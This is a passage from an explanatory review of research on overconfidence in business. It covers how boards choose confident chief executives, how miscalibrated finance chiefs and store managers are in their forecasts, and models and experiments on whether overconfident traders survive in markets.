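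| Kind of company | Did confidence help candidates more here? | Value after a confident appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes; no significant effect in small companies | Higher |
| Low-risk | Yes | Higher |
| Little research or patenting | Yes | Not tested separately |
| Many acquisitions | Yes | No clear difference |
| Busy directors | Yes | No clear difference |
| Directors protected from removal | Yes | No clear difference |

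The gains at large and low-risk companies are the best evidence for matching. Confident new chief executives also invested more and obtained more patents without spending significantly more on research. Part of the link between confidence and company value could be mechanical, since both the confidence score and Tobin's Q rise with the share price. But Banerjee and colleagues found much the same when they used changes in Q. A gain in value still doesn't show what the board intended, because a board that promoted whoever had the best results could end up with a confident chief executive and benefit by luck.

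The hypotheses are also too flexible for some of these tests. The matching hypothesis was meant to cover both sluggish companies that needed a change and innovative ones that wanted to carry on, so appointing a confident chief executive at either would fit it. It predicted that company value would rise or stay the same, while the board failure hypothesis predicted that value would fall or stay the same. Finding no clear change in value under busy boards is therefore consistent with both.

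Board failure can mean promoting an overconfident person by accident or choosing one deliberately for bad reasons. A director who sits on five boards may have no time to find out whether an executive's success came from a gamble. Directors who have approved a string of acquisitions may want a chief executive who will make more of them. Banerjee and colleagues found signs of both. Confidence helped candidates most where many directors held several other posts, and this advantage grew with the number of posts. Confidence also helped more at companies whose past acquisitions had gone worse.

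The result for busy directors comes closest to testing accidental selection, because an overstretched board should be worst at telling luck from skill. But the result could also arise because busy directors rely on interviews and first impressions, which favor confident people even if they have taken no risks. Company size is another possible explanation, since experienced directors in demand elsewhere tend to sit on the boards of large companies, where confidence helped candidates anyway. Banerjee and colleagues split their sample by one characteristic at a time, so they could not fully separate the effect of busy directors from that of company size.

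The 2014 version of the study concluded that busy boards did not seem to be picking lucky people of low ability, since the companies did no worse afterwards. The published article, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), puts much more weight on the opposite reading, that busy and entrenched boards might confuse luck with skill. It also uses a larger sample, which UNSW Business School's *Succession planning checklist* gives as 10,595 top executives between 1994 and 2016. Both versions found that boards tend to promote the more confident insider, but the effect of 4.6 percentage points comes from the smaller 2014 sample.

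In its article, UNSW Business School recommends limiting how many other directorships a director may hold and surveying candidates well before a vacancy arises. Both recommendations follow from the view that overconfident executives are promoted because boards fail. Mark Humphery-Jenner, one of the researchers, also says in the article that a company in need of renewal might reasonably choose a more confident executive, so he has not ruled out the matching hypothesis.

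### Successors to retired and dismissed chief executives

If boards promote overconfident people by accident, they should stop once they notice the problem, which they are likely to do when they have to dismiss a chief executive. Li and Tong (2022), in *Who shall succeed?*, compared the successors boards chose after a retirement with those they chose after a dismissal. They concluded that boards tend to replace a retiring chief executive with someone about as confident, and a dismissed one with someone who is neither overconfident nor diffident.

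An earlier version, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, gives detailed figures for 707 retirements and 356 forced departures between 1992 and 2010. Li and Tong classed executives as overconfident if they kept options when the share price was at least double the exercise price, and as diffident if they exercised options with a gain of 30% or less. Each label required at least two instances. They called everyone else rational, although ordinary habits with options don't show that a person is calibrated.

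They classified the senior managers the board could choose from as well as those it chose, so their data can be used to examine the selection effect directly.

| Departure | Overconfident share of senior managers | Overconfident share of internal successors |
|---|---|---|
| An overconfident chief executive retires | 49.5% | 60.3% |
| An overconfident chief executive is forced out | 43.4% | 39.8% |
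| Any retirement, innovative industries | 33.7% | 43.6% |
| Any retirement, other industries | 24.6% | 37.0% |
| Any forced departure, innovative industries | 28.0% | 31.9% |
| Any forced departure, other industries | 24.3% | 23.8% |

After retirements, the successors were 10 to 12 percentage points more overconfident than the pool. After forced departures, the differences were small and not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if contests favor overconfident people until the board becomes wary.

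However, Li and Tong's main classification includes a successor's years as chief executive as well as the years before, so it covers more years for winners than for losers. This makes winners more likely to be classified as overconfident, because the test is whether an executive kept such options at least twice. An executive who keeps them in one year out of five, at random, would qualify 18% of the time over four years and 62% of the time over ten. Li and Tong report similar results using only the years before promotion, which is the fairer comparison. The bias also cannot explain why the gap disappeared after forced departures, unless those successors had much shorter tenures.

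The evidence only partly supports the claim that boards correct their mistake after dismissing an overconfident chief executive. Rational managers made up 52.7% of the pool and 55.6% of the insiders who succeeded fired overconfident chiefs, a difference that could easily be chance. Boards seem to have stopped favoring overconfident insiders, but it isn't clear that they started avoiding them. They hired outsiders for 28% of vacancies after a forced departure, compared with 11% after a retirement. Of the 38 outsiders who replaced a fired overconfident chief, 79% counted as rational. But executives who change companies usually have to use their old options or lose them, so they have had less opportunity to keep any too long and be counted as overconfident.

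Share prices may also explain part of the contrast between retirement and dismissal. Suppose a company's executives have options with an exercise price of $20. At a share price of $45, all the executives who keep their options meet the test for overconfidence. If the price falls to $30 and the board fires the chief executive, none of them meets the test any longer, even though their beliefs haven't changed. Companies that forced out their chief executive had done worse than their industries in the year before. Comparing successors with other managers at the same company reduces this problem, but comparing successors after a retirement with successors after a dismissal does not.

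Li and Tong's published article adds that boards also favored rational successors in recessions and when the company changed strategy around the time of the succession. The finding about strategy fits poorly with the matching hypothesis, under which a company that wants a new strategy should look for an overconfident leader. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li and Tong looked at actual changes in strategy, while Banerjee and colleagues inferred a need for change from a company's low risk and slow growth. A company can need a new strategy for years without adopting one. Supporters of the matching hypothesis still have to explain why companies that did change strategy tended to choose rational successors.

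### After the appointment

In 2011 Campbell and colleagues tested Goel and Thakor's prediction about dismissals, using option records for 3,352 chief executives from 1992 to 2006. Malmendier and Tate report that Campbell and colleagues found chief executives with relatively high or low optimism more likely to lose their jobs than those in the middle. According to Li and Tong, the pattern held only at companies with good governance. Li and Tong also report that Choi and colleagues, in a 2013 study that extended beyond the United States, found overconfident chief executives more likely to be fired whatever the quality of governance.

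Li and Tong's figures imply that boards forced out about 9% of overconfident chief executives, 7% of rational ones and 10% of diffident ones. The figure for diffident executives is based on only about 25 people. The definition of a forced departure is also broad. It includes anyone under 59 who left for a reason other than death and did not stay on the board, so it would count a successful 50-year-old who moved to a better job.

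Boards may dismiss overconfident chief executives more often because those executives take bigger risks and so have more disasters, even if the boards never detect the overconfidence. Li and Tong adjusted for the company's returns and volatility and still found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to be forced out, which suggests that poor results in the preceding year don't fully explain the dismissals. Because overconfident chief executives are dismissed more often, a count of sitting chief executives understates how many overconfident people boards appoint.

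Overconfident chief executives had invested more than was typical for their industry. This excess shrank significantly after they were forced out but not after they retired, as one would expect if the old chief executive had been the problem. However, a board that has just fired someone for spending too much might limit any successor's spending, so the change in investment need not come from a change in the chief executive's confidence.

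A cautious successor may not be the right choice for a company in trouble. In *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, Kowalzick and colleagues (2023) found that overconfidence damaged a turnaround when the chief executive had led the company into decline, and that replacing such a person helped. Overconfident successors hired during the decline improved the turnaround. Exploratory analyses suggested that overconfidence distorts the two groups' view of the decline in different ways. One possible explanation is that a chief executive who caused the trouble may deny how bad it is, whereas a newcomer has no reason to deny it and may be overconfident only about her ability to fix it.

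If Kowalzick and colleagues are right, the boards in Li and Tong's study that chose rational successors in bad times may have given up some of the benefit of replacing their chief executive. But companies choose their successors, and a bold executive may agree to join a failing company only if she can see that it is worth saving. Overconfident newcomers would then get better results even if their overconfidence contributed nothing.

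Outside rules might restrain overconfident leaders too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Goel and Thakor predicted that it would give investors more precise information but reduce investment. It could also have changed who became chief executive, by making the risks behind good results easier to see. Banerjee and colleagues found in 2014 that confident executives were more likely to win promotion both before and after the law, so it did not end their advantage, although it may have reduced it. The law's effect is hard to separate from the effects of falling share prices and shrinking option grants in the same years, because every listed American company came under it at about the same time.

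A law like this may do more to limit what overconfident chief executives can do than to keep them from the job. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, boards with fewer independent directors were somewhat more inclined to promote confident executives, but the relationship was fairly weak. The researchers suggest that outside directors scrutinize candidates more independently but know less about how the company works. An outside director can easily see that a division made a large profit but has more trouble finding out what it risked to do so.

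### Careers that left no record

All these studies cover only people who had already reached the top few posts, because companies disclose option holdings only for their best-paid executives. They miss anyone who took a large risk at 35 and lost her job over it. In the earlier example of 1,000 managers, the overconfident share rose from 20% of the pool to 41% of those who cleared the 5% bar. If those 67 people became the company's senior executives and the board then chose a chief executive from them at random, a researcher with option records would find no selection effect, even though earlier contests had roughly doubled the overconfident share. The gaps found by Banerjee and colleagues and by Li and Tong could therefore be the last part of a much larger effect.

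Leaving out the managers who failed also makes risk-taking look safer than it is. In the example, 173 of the 200 overconfident managers fell below the threshold for promotion, so a young manager who studied only the careers of the other 27 would overestimate her own chances.

Option records also begin too late to rule out that success made the winners overconfident. Banerjee and colleagues measured confidence before the appointment, so at least some of it developed before the executives took the top job. But by then the candidates had typically had long and successful careers. Haufler (2026) nonetheless attributes top executives' overconfidence to their habit of crediting past success to their own ability, and cites both Gervais and Odean's model of learning and Goel and Thakor's model of promotion in support. The two models differ on whether success or overconfidence comes first, but both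 predict that an executive about to become chief will have a high confidence score.

The largest gap in this research is the lack of evidence on risk. None of the researchers observed which projects the candidates had chosen, how much their divisions' results varied, or whether the board had compared those results. A confident executive may have won by taking big risks, or by working harder, interviewing better or asking for the job more openly. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need several years of results for each candidate's division. Many companies keep these figures in their internal accounts, including those for managers who failed and left.

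## Surveys, forecasts and psychological assessments of managers

Researchers who use option records infer executives' beliefs from what the executives did with their own money. A more direct method is to ask managers for forecasts and check how often the forecasts are right. If the forecasts are given as ranges, researchers can also measure overprecision, which is the error in Goel and Thakor's model and is poorly measured by option records.

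### Finance chiefs and the stock market

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the following year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. Returns fell between the two figures only 36.3% of the time, compared with the 80% expected if the executives were calibrated.

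The executives' ranges were too narrow. Returns fell below the range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time. If the main problem had been optimism, most of the misses would have been below. The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

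The hit rate is weaker evidence than it would be if the 13,300 forecasts were independent, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same number. None of the 280 executives who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the crash that followed. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap between forecasts and put the standard error at 7.8 percentage points, so the hit rate is still far below 80%. The hit rate was only 59% even in the calm market between June 2003 and November 2006.

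The executives' forecasts had no detectable power to predict returns, so there is little reason to think they knew something about the coming year that justified giving narrower ranges than past returns implied. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, executives estimated how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of them came within a year of it. Those who were further off were no more overprecise than the rest.

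To turn each range into a measure of overprecision, Ben-David and colleagues first estimated the standard deviation that the executive had in mind:

*s* = (high figure − low figure) / 2.65.

A range of 14.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 5.5%, when the historical figure was 13.9%. The researchers then reversed the sign, so that narrower ranges scored higher, and rescaled the scores within each survey to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rescaling removes the effect of market changes on everybody's ranges, but it also makes the score relative, so a score of zero means that an executive is as overprecise as the average finance chief, not that she is calibrated. With typical figures from the surveys, an executive whose range is 10 points wide scores about 0.4, and one who expects the historical standard deviation scores about −1.9.

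The surveys suggest that some executives are consistently more overprecise than others, which must be true for a contest to favor overprecise people. In a later, larger set of these forecasts, a quarter of the ranges were 6 points wide or less and a quarter were 20 points or more, a much bigger difference than the factor of 1.5 in the earlier examples. When executives answered again at least a year later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.53. Overprecision seems to be a fairly stable trait, although a single answer measures it only roughly.

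Goel and Thakor's argument also requires overprecise people to take more risk. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about their own companies' projects. Companies whose finance chiefs were more overprecise invested and borrowed more, and their investment rose in the years after the finance chief arrived. This fits the argument, but Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overprecision caused the investment. A company that already planned to expand might have looked for a bold finance chief.

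### What finance chiefs learn from their misses

Managers who won promotions through overprecision might be well calibrated by the time they reached the top if feedback corrected it. To test whether it does, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the surveys to 2017 and followed executives who had answered more than once. The market's return fell within the executives' ranges 31.5% of the time over the whole period, but only 24.0% of the time in the surveys since the middle of 2011. The average range was about as wide as before, so the drop probably reflects the market's returns in those years more than a change in the executives.

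Executives whose forecast range missed the actual return widened their next range by about 2.0 points, from an average of 12.3. Those whose range contained the return narrowed theirs by 5.6 points. A range that matched the history of returns would have been 40.6 points wide, so an executive who added 2 points after every miss would need 14 misses in a row to reach that width. The adjustments also shrank with repeated misses, from 3.0 points after the first to nothing by the ninth. The quarter of executives who were most overprecise at the start adjusted least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best-calibrated quarter.

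Boutros and colleagues explain this by how firmly people hold their beliefs. In a simple version of such learning, someone believes that the standard deviation of returns is *s*, as firmly as if she had watched the market for *n* years. If the next return differs from her forecast by *d*, she should revise her estimate of the variance to

(*n* · *s*² + *d*²) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a standard deviation of 5.5% and is wrong by 17 points, a typical deviation for the stock market. If she gives her initial belief as much weight as five years of evidence, she raises her standard deviation to 8.6% and widens her range by 8 points. If she gives it as much weight as 20 years, she raises it to 6.5% and widens her range by less than 3 points, about as much as the executives did after their first miss. Each further year makes her belief firmer and the next adjustment smaller.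 She can therefore respond logically to every miss and still be overprecise for much of her career.

The finance chiefs may have learned even less than the main estimates suggest, because some of the adjustment may not be learning. Those who miss have often given a narrower range than they usually do, so their next one will tend to be wider even if they ignore the miss. Ranges averaged 14.3 points wide overall, 11.7 when they missed and 20.7 when they contained the actual result. Given a correlation of 0.53 between one range's width and the next, this effect alone would widen ranges by about 1.2 points after a miss and narrow them by about 3.0 after a success. Before adjusting for differences between people and quarters, Boutros and colleagues found that ranges widened by 1.6 points after a miss and narrowed by 2.7 after a success.

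### Store managers who compete every quarter

Finance chiefs aren't paid to predict the stock market, and they may not closely follow how their forecasts turn out. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studies managers who had much better reasons to learn from their results. Each ran a store in a food and drink chain, and every quarter the company ranked them on profits, sales growth, service and a senior manager's evaluation. The ranking determined their bonuses, which were typically 36% of base salary for the top fifth and 13% for the bottom fifth. After each quarter, every manager received the full ranking in a table and discussed it with a superior.

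Late in 2015, Huffman and colleagues asked the managers which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. The question tests for overplacement, which means overestimating one's rank relative to others. A third of the managers expected to be in the top fifth. 47% predicted a better result than they got, and 17% predicted a worse one.

As with the drivers in the first section, this doesn't prove that the managers were unreasonable, so Huffman and colleagues compared each prediction with one the manager could have made from her own record. They used a statistical model to estimate the most likely result from her previous eight quarters. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% were more optimistic than the model and 21% were more pessimistic. The sample is small, but managers were similarly overconfident when the researchers used only three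 past quarters, which let them include people with less experience.

Managers might also have known things that their past ranks did not show, such as how good a newly hired assistant was. If they were learning from this knowledge, their predictions should have become more accurate with experience. But managers with less than two years in the job were right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for those with two years or more.

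Huffman and colleagues found a possible reason why the feedback had so little effect. They asked managers to recall their rank from an earlier quarter, which they had been told about two months before, and paid $1.50 for an answer within 10 places. Only about a fifth managed this. Another 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24% a worse one. On average, managers placed themselves more than 30 places too high, in a company with roughly 230 to 300 stores. The best performers remembered their ranks quite accurately, while flattering errors were most common among managers who had performed poorly.

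Managers with flattering memories were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. Huffman and colleagues interpret this as evidence of motivated beliefs: people distort their memories because they enjoy thinking well of themselves or because confidence helps them work. Overconfidence could also cause the false memories, since a manager who has forgotten her rank may guess it from how good she thinks she is. Either way, she treats a false memory as evidence, and the company's feedback no longer corrects her.

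The managers who had done best were less likely to be overconfident than those who had done worse, which doesn't fit well with the idea that success makes people overconfident. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because managers the model already places in the top fifth can't predict a better result. But the results show that people can remain overconfident without a run of victories.

The ranking did not seem to favor overconfident managers. They performed no better or worse than the others and were about as likely to stay with the company. But they hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment, gave employees less discretion. Huffman and colleagues did not study which managers the company promoted or whether overconfident managers' results varied more, so they could not test whether overconfident managers would win a contest for a single senior post.

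### What the option-based measure captures

Directly measured traits can also help check the option-based measure of overconfidence. Kaplan and colleagues used assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that companies and investors hire to evaluate candidates for senior management. Its interviewers spent about four hours with each candidate, discussing the candidate's life from childhood onward, and then graded a long list of traits. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 became chief executives of public companies, and nine of those were overconfident by the option-based measure.

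These nine scored significantly lower on ten of the 28 traits that Kaplan and colleagues analyzed. They had weaker professional networks, analytical skills, creativity and work ethic. They were also less organized, less calm under pressure, slower to act, less likely to keep commitments, worse at listening and less open to criticism.

Several of these differences fit earlier psychological research, in which overconfident people plan badly, listen less and seek less advice, but others don't. In the 2020 version of their study, Kaplan and colleagues note that this research also describes overconfident people as decisive and less prone to stress, so these executives should have been faster and calmer than the others. The evidence on creativity and work ethic is mixed.

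The ten differences also overlap, because people graded high on one trait tended to be graded high on the rest. When Kaplan and colleagues combined the grades into four broader factors, only the first, which they interpret as general ability, was significantly lower among the executives who had kept their options. They connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that less competent people overestimate themselves more because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. A less able executive might also keep his options too long because he doesn't know when to exercise them. Some of the traits fit procrastination at least as well as overconfidence, since a disorganized executive who is slow to act could easily put off exercising an option for years.

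To separate overconfidence from low ability, Kaplan and colleagues examined how closely companies' investment followed their cash flow. Earlier researchers had found a closer link under chief executives who held on to their stock options. In this sample, the link was also closer under less able chief executives, but the option-based measure still made a difference after they adjusted for ability. This suggests the measure captures something besides low ability, though nine people are too few to say much about what that is. The same pattern appeared, but was weaker, under a looser definition that classed 25 of the 67 as overconfident.

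Their best support for reading the measure as overconfidence comes from companies' published profit forecasts. Chief executives whose companies forecast higher profits than they went on to earn had similar traits to those who kept their options, including lower general ability. Those who gave a single figure instead of a range, a rough sign of overprecision, did not have a consistent set of traits. The option-based measure therefore seems closer to overestimation than to overprecision, but it is only indirect evidence of overestimation because ghSMART never graded overconfidence itself.

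A promotion contest could also explain why the executives who kept their options had lower ability. Overconfident winners were less able than other winners both in the earlier example of 1,000 managers and in Bastani and colleagues' model. Ability does seem to matter in these contests, since Kaplan and colleagues report that the chief executives companies hired had more general ability than other candidates. To tell the Dunning-Kruger effect from the effect of a contest, a researcher would need to know whether less able people were more overconfident among all 2,600 candidates. Researchers cannot use the option-based measure for this, because most of the candidates never became chief executives of public companies and never had to disclose their options.

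### Overconfidence in adolescence and careers in middle age

All the managers discussed in this section had succeeded at something before anybody measured their confidence. Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure (2022), in *The gender gap in top jobs*, avoided this problem by using measurements from childhood and adolescence. They studied about 3,600 people from a group born in Britain in 1970 whom researchers have followed ever since (Shure and Adamecz, 2023, *Overconfidence dictates who gets 'top jobs'*). They compared scores on cognitive tests taken at 5, 10 and 16 with people's ratings of their own abilities, and treated those who rated themselves higher than their scores justified as overconfident. This mainly measures overestimation.

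Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure found that overconfident people were more likely to hold a top job at age 42. Men were 19% more likely than women to overrate themselves, and 24% of men had a top job compared with 16% of women. Overconfidence accounted for up to 11% of this 8-point gap, or about 0.9 percentage points. After the researchers took account of whether people had gone to university and what they had studied, it accounted for 6%, or about half a point.

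These shares do not measure how much overconfidence helps a person's career, because they also depend on how much men and women differ in overconfidence. Suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women were overconfident, and that overconfidence raised anyone's chance of a top job by 9 percentage points. Overconfidence would then add only 0.9 points to the gap between men and women. If men and women were equally overconfident, it would explain none of the gap, however much it helped each person.

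These people's overconfidence was measured before their careers began, so success at work cannot have caused it. If overconfident teenagers are more likely to have top jobs 26 years later, learning from success cannot fully explain overconfidence at the top. It may still play a part, since early success at school could have raised both a teenager's opinion of herself and her later prospects. Tests can also miss a talent. A 16-year-old with such a talent would be right to rate herself above her scores, and that talent might later get her a top job. Using several tests at different ages makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

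Measuring overconfidence early does not separate selection by contest from self-selection, because both start with people who are already overconfident. The smaller share after adjusting for education is consistent with self-selection, since overconfident teenagers may apply for more ambitious courses, which lead to better jobs. Shure and Adamecz suggest that overconfident people also put themselves forward for promotion sooner and more often. To see whether employers favored them as well, researchers would need to know which jobs people applied for and failed to get.

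Overconfidence explained 12% of the gender gap in top jobs in law, economics and management, but none of it in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Shure and Adamecz think this may be because scientific and technical jobs depend more on technical skill. If so, overconfident people may do better where employers find competence harder to judge, as they did in Ronay and colleagues' experiments on first impressions. But the definition of a top job also included doctors, lawyers and senior police officers, and about a fifth of the people in the study held such a job. Many people in these jobs qualified through examinations rather than by beating rivals to a single post, so the study offers only loose evidence about chief executives.

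### Are managers more overconfident than other people?

Most of this research shows that managers are overconfident, but not that they are more overconfident than the people they outcompeted. Huffman and colleagues gave their prediction task only to store managers, and Kaplan and colleagues compared chief executives with one another. Only Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure compared people who reached senior jobs with people who did not, and they measured overestimation, not overprecision.

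The only available comparison suggests that managers are about as overprecise as other people. Ben-David and colleagues say that the finance chiefs' hit rate was similar to those in earlier experiments, in which most participants were students. They also cite Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, who found that Japanese chief executives' ranges for the Japanese stock market were right 36.3% of the time, the same rate as for the American finance chiefs. Finance chiefs at large companies had a slightly higher hit rate than those at smaller companies (38.0% compared with 34.2%), though one might expect the opposite if every promotion made overprecision more common.

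These comparisons are too rough to rule out a selection effect. The students answered different questions, often about general knowledge, and the Japanese market was more volatile than the American one. Finance chiefs may also differ from other executives. In the ghSMART assessments, candidates for finance chief tended to be more analytical and less charismatic than candidates for chief executive, and boards may prefer caution in someone who manages the accounts.

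Even a strong selection effect might be hard to see in average hit rates. In the example of 1,000 managers, the overconfident ones' 80% ranges would contain the outcome about 61% of the time. The average hit rate would fall only from 76% among the candidates to 72% among those who cleared the 5% bar, even though the overconfident share had doubled. Researchers would need about 1,900 independent forecasts from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference that small. They would have to ask managers and unpromoted colleagues of similar age and education about many unrelated quantities, because forecasts of a single stock market index would all depend on the same return. Alternatively, they could compare the widths of the two groups' ranges for the same quantities.

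## Traders and fund managers

A company chooses a new chief executive every few years, but traders gain or lose money every day, so many economists have expected financial markets to weed out bad judgment. In the best-known version of this argument, Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that irrational traders buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, so they lose money until they have to leave. If he was right, overconfident people should be rare among experienced traders. Other economists have since described several ways in which a trader who underestimates risk could earn more than one who judges it accurately, and outlast him.

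### Getting rich by underestimating risk

In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues modeled investors who misjudge how much returns vary. An investor who underestimates the risk of shares buys more of them. Since risky investments usually pay more on average than safe ones, he earns a higher average return than an equally risk-averse investor who judges the risk correctly. De Long and colleagues found that such investors can eventually hold a large share of all wealth, with a probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more.

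A textbook rule for dividing savings between shares and a safe investment shows how this could happen. The rule is to put into shares a fraction of one's wealth equal to

*m* / (γ · *s*²),

where *m* is the average return on shares above the safe rate, *s* is the standard deviation that the investor expects and γ is her dislike of risk. Suppose *m* is 6%, the true standard deviation is 20% and γ is 3, the value in the earlier example about stock options. A calibrated investor puts half her wealth into shares. One who underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of 1.5 borrows a little and puts in 113%. Allowing for the damage that large losses do to long-run growth, his wealth typically grows 4.2% a year faster than the safe rate, and hers 2.5%. After 50 years he has about an 83% chance of being the richer of the two.

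The calibrated investor's choice is right for her, because she prefers a smaller fortune with less chance of ruin. The overconfident investor gets richer by taking a gamble that he would refuse if he saw it clearly. His error helps him only because her caution keeps her from holding the amount of shares that maximizes growth. If she cared only about long-run growth (a γ of 1), she would already hold that amount, and any error would leave him behind. In this example, his wealth grows more slowly than hers if he underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of more than about 2.2.

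De Long and colleagues' investors earn more on average, so unlike the overconfident managers in Goel and Thakor's contest, they can prosper even if nobody singles out the top few.

However, these investors do not affect prices, while enthusiasm in real markets often does. In *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, Hirshleifer and Luo (2000) give the example of TheGlobe.com, an internet company that went public at $9 a share on November 13, 1998. The price reached $97 within hours but had fallen by about a third by the end of the day, so many people who had rushed to buy lost heavily. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2001) studied economies in which traders collectively set prices, and found that irrational traders did not survive in the long run if people also spent money along the way.

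### Trading harder on good information

Hirshleifer and Luo found that overconfident traders survive even when their trades affect prices. In their model, calibrated and overconfident traders see the same signal about what an asset will pay, which equals the true payoff plus an error. Overconfident traders underestimate the standard deviation of that error by a factor of *C*, so they think the signal is more precise than it is. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden need for cash, and so push the price away from what the asset is worth.

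Both kinds of informed trader buy when the signal looks good compared with the price, and sell when it looks bad. Working through their demands shows that the overconfident trader adds an extra purchase of

(signal − price) · (*C*² − 1) / (*a* · *v*),

where *a* is his dislike of risk and *v* is the true variance of the signal's error. The signal is valid, so this extra trading earns money on average by correcting the noise traders' mispricing. A calibrated trader sees the same opportunity but takes less of it because she knows how often the signal is wrong.

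The advantage shrinks as overconfident traders multiply. Their combined orders make the price follow the signal too closely, including its errors, and calibrated traders can then profit by betting against them. Hirshleifer and Luo assume that whichever type makes more profit becomes more common, for example because traders copy others who did better. The overconfident share then settles at

*a*² · *V*ₙ · *V*ₚ / (*C*² − 1),

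or at 100% if this comes to more than one. Here *V*ₙ is the variance of noise trading and *V*ₚ the variance of the asset's payoff. If the top line equals 1, traders who underestimate the error by a factor of 1.5 end up as 80% of the informed traders. At a factor of 2 they end up as 33%, and at a factor of 3 as 13%. At a factor of 1.4 they drive out the calibrated traders completely. With no noise trading, or with traders who think their signal is perfect, the overconfident disappear.

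Mild overconfidence therefore does best, as it does in Santos-Pinto's effort contest but not in a simple contest for the top result. The model still resembles the promotion contest in one important way, which is that traders copy others based on their profits without allowing for risk. Hirshleifer and Luo argue that this is realistic, since an observer can learn more from a single result about someone's profit than about the risk behind it. The overconfident traders earn more but are worse off by their own standards, because they would want less risk if they judged it correctly.

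The result depends on how the market works. A later theoretical study, *On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment*, describes a competitive market in which underestimating risk gives irrational traders no advantage in exploiting noise traders' mistakes.

### Making a rival retreat

Hirshleifer and Luo's traders are too small to worry about how their own orders move the price. *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two informed traders who are large enough for this to matter. In their model, an overconfident trader can earn more than his calibrated rival, and more than he would if he were calibrated, because his overconfidence commits him to trading aggressively.

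Suppose two fund managers get information that implies a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each thousand shares either of them buys raises the price by $1. For simplicity, both pay the final price. If both interpret the information correctly, each buys 4,000 shares and makes $16,000. Now suppose one manager reads too much into the same information and thinks the share is worth $15 more than its price. If his rival knows this, she expects him to drive up the price and buys only 3,000 shares, while he buys 6,000. He makes $18,000 and she makes $9,000.

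| | Fund B's manager is calibrated | Fund B's manager is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund A's manager is calibrated** | A makes $16,000, B makes $16,000 | A makes $9,000, B makes $18,000 |
| **Fund A's manager is overconfident** | A makes $18,000, B makes $9,000 | A makes $10,000, B makes $10,000 |

Each fund earns more with an overconfident manager, whatever the other fund does. So both hire one, and both make $6,000 less than if neither had. Kyle and Wang found that funds can end up in this prisoner's dilemma for some values of the model's parameters.

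The commitment works only if the rival knows about it. If she expected a calibrated opponent and bought 4,000 shares as before, the overconfident manager would buy 5,500 and make only $13,750. As Hirshleifer and Luo point out, the informed traders must also be large enough to move prices noticeably. The bias must be moderate too. In this example, a manager who thought the share was worth more than $18 above its price would earn less than a calibrated one, even though his rival would buy even fewer shares.

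This is a model of deliberate hiring, so the funds must be able to recognize overconfident managers.

### Whether overconfidence pays in a laboratory market

Wang, Friedman and Bowen, in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, set up a market in which they could measure overprecision before anyone traded. The asset paid more in a good state than in a bad one, and each participant saw a few balls drawn from a hidden bag as private evidence about the state. Each ball pointed to the true state 60% of the time if the bag was low-precision and 80% of the time if it was high-precision. If two low-precision balls both point to the good state, that state is 69% likely, so a participant who put the probability at 80% would be overconfident by 11 percentage points.

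Overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in some of the markets where everyone knew how good the others' information was. It reduced their profits when traders knew the quality of only their own information, which Wang and colleagues consider the most realistic case. They also found some evidence that overconfident participants traded at worse prices in certain markets, but no evidence that these participants traded more often.

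These results weaken the case that overconfident traders survive because they earn more. They don't refute it, because the models predict an advantage only under particular conditions, such as enough noise trading or a rival who knows the trader is overconfident. In *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016) describe a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where individuals and professional asset managers trade aggressively even when they take on high risk and earn low returns after costs. If overconfidence causes this trading, the overconfidence must persist for some reason other than profit.

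### A trader who credits his wins to skill

A simplified version of the model by Gervais and Odean shows how several good periods could make a trader overconfident. Suppose half of all new traders are skilled and make the right call 75% of the time, while the rest are right 50% of the time. Nobody knows at the start which traders are skilled.

A skilled trader is 1.5 times as likely to win as an unskilled one and half as likely to lose. A calibrated trader therefore multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 1.5 after each win and halves them after each loss. A trader who takes too much credit for wins treats each one as 20% stronger evidence of skill than it is, so he multiplies his odds by 1.8 after each win but also halves them after each loss.

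| Wins in a row | Calibrated trader's probability of being skilled | Probability according to the trader who takes too much credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 2 | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 84% | 91% |

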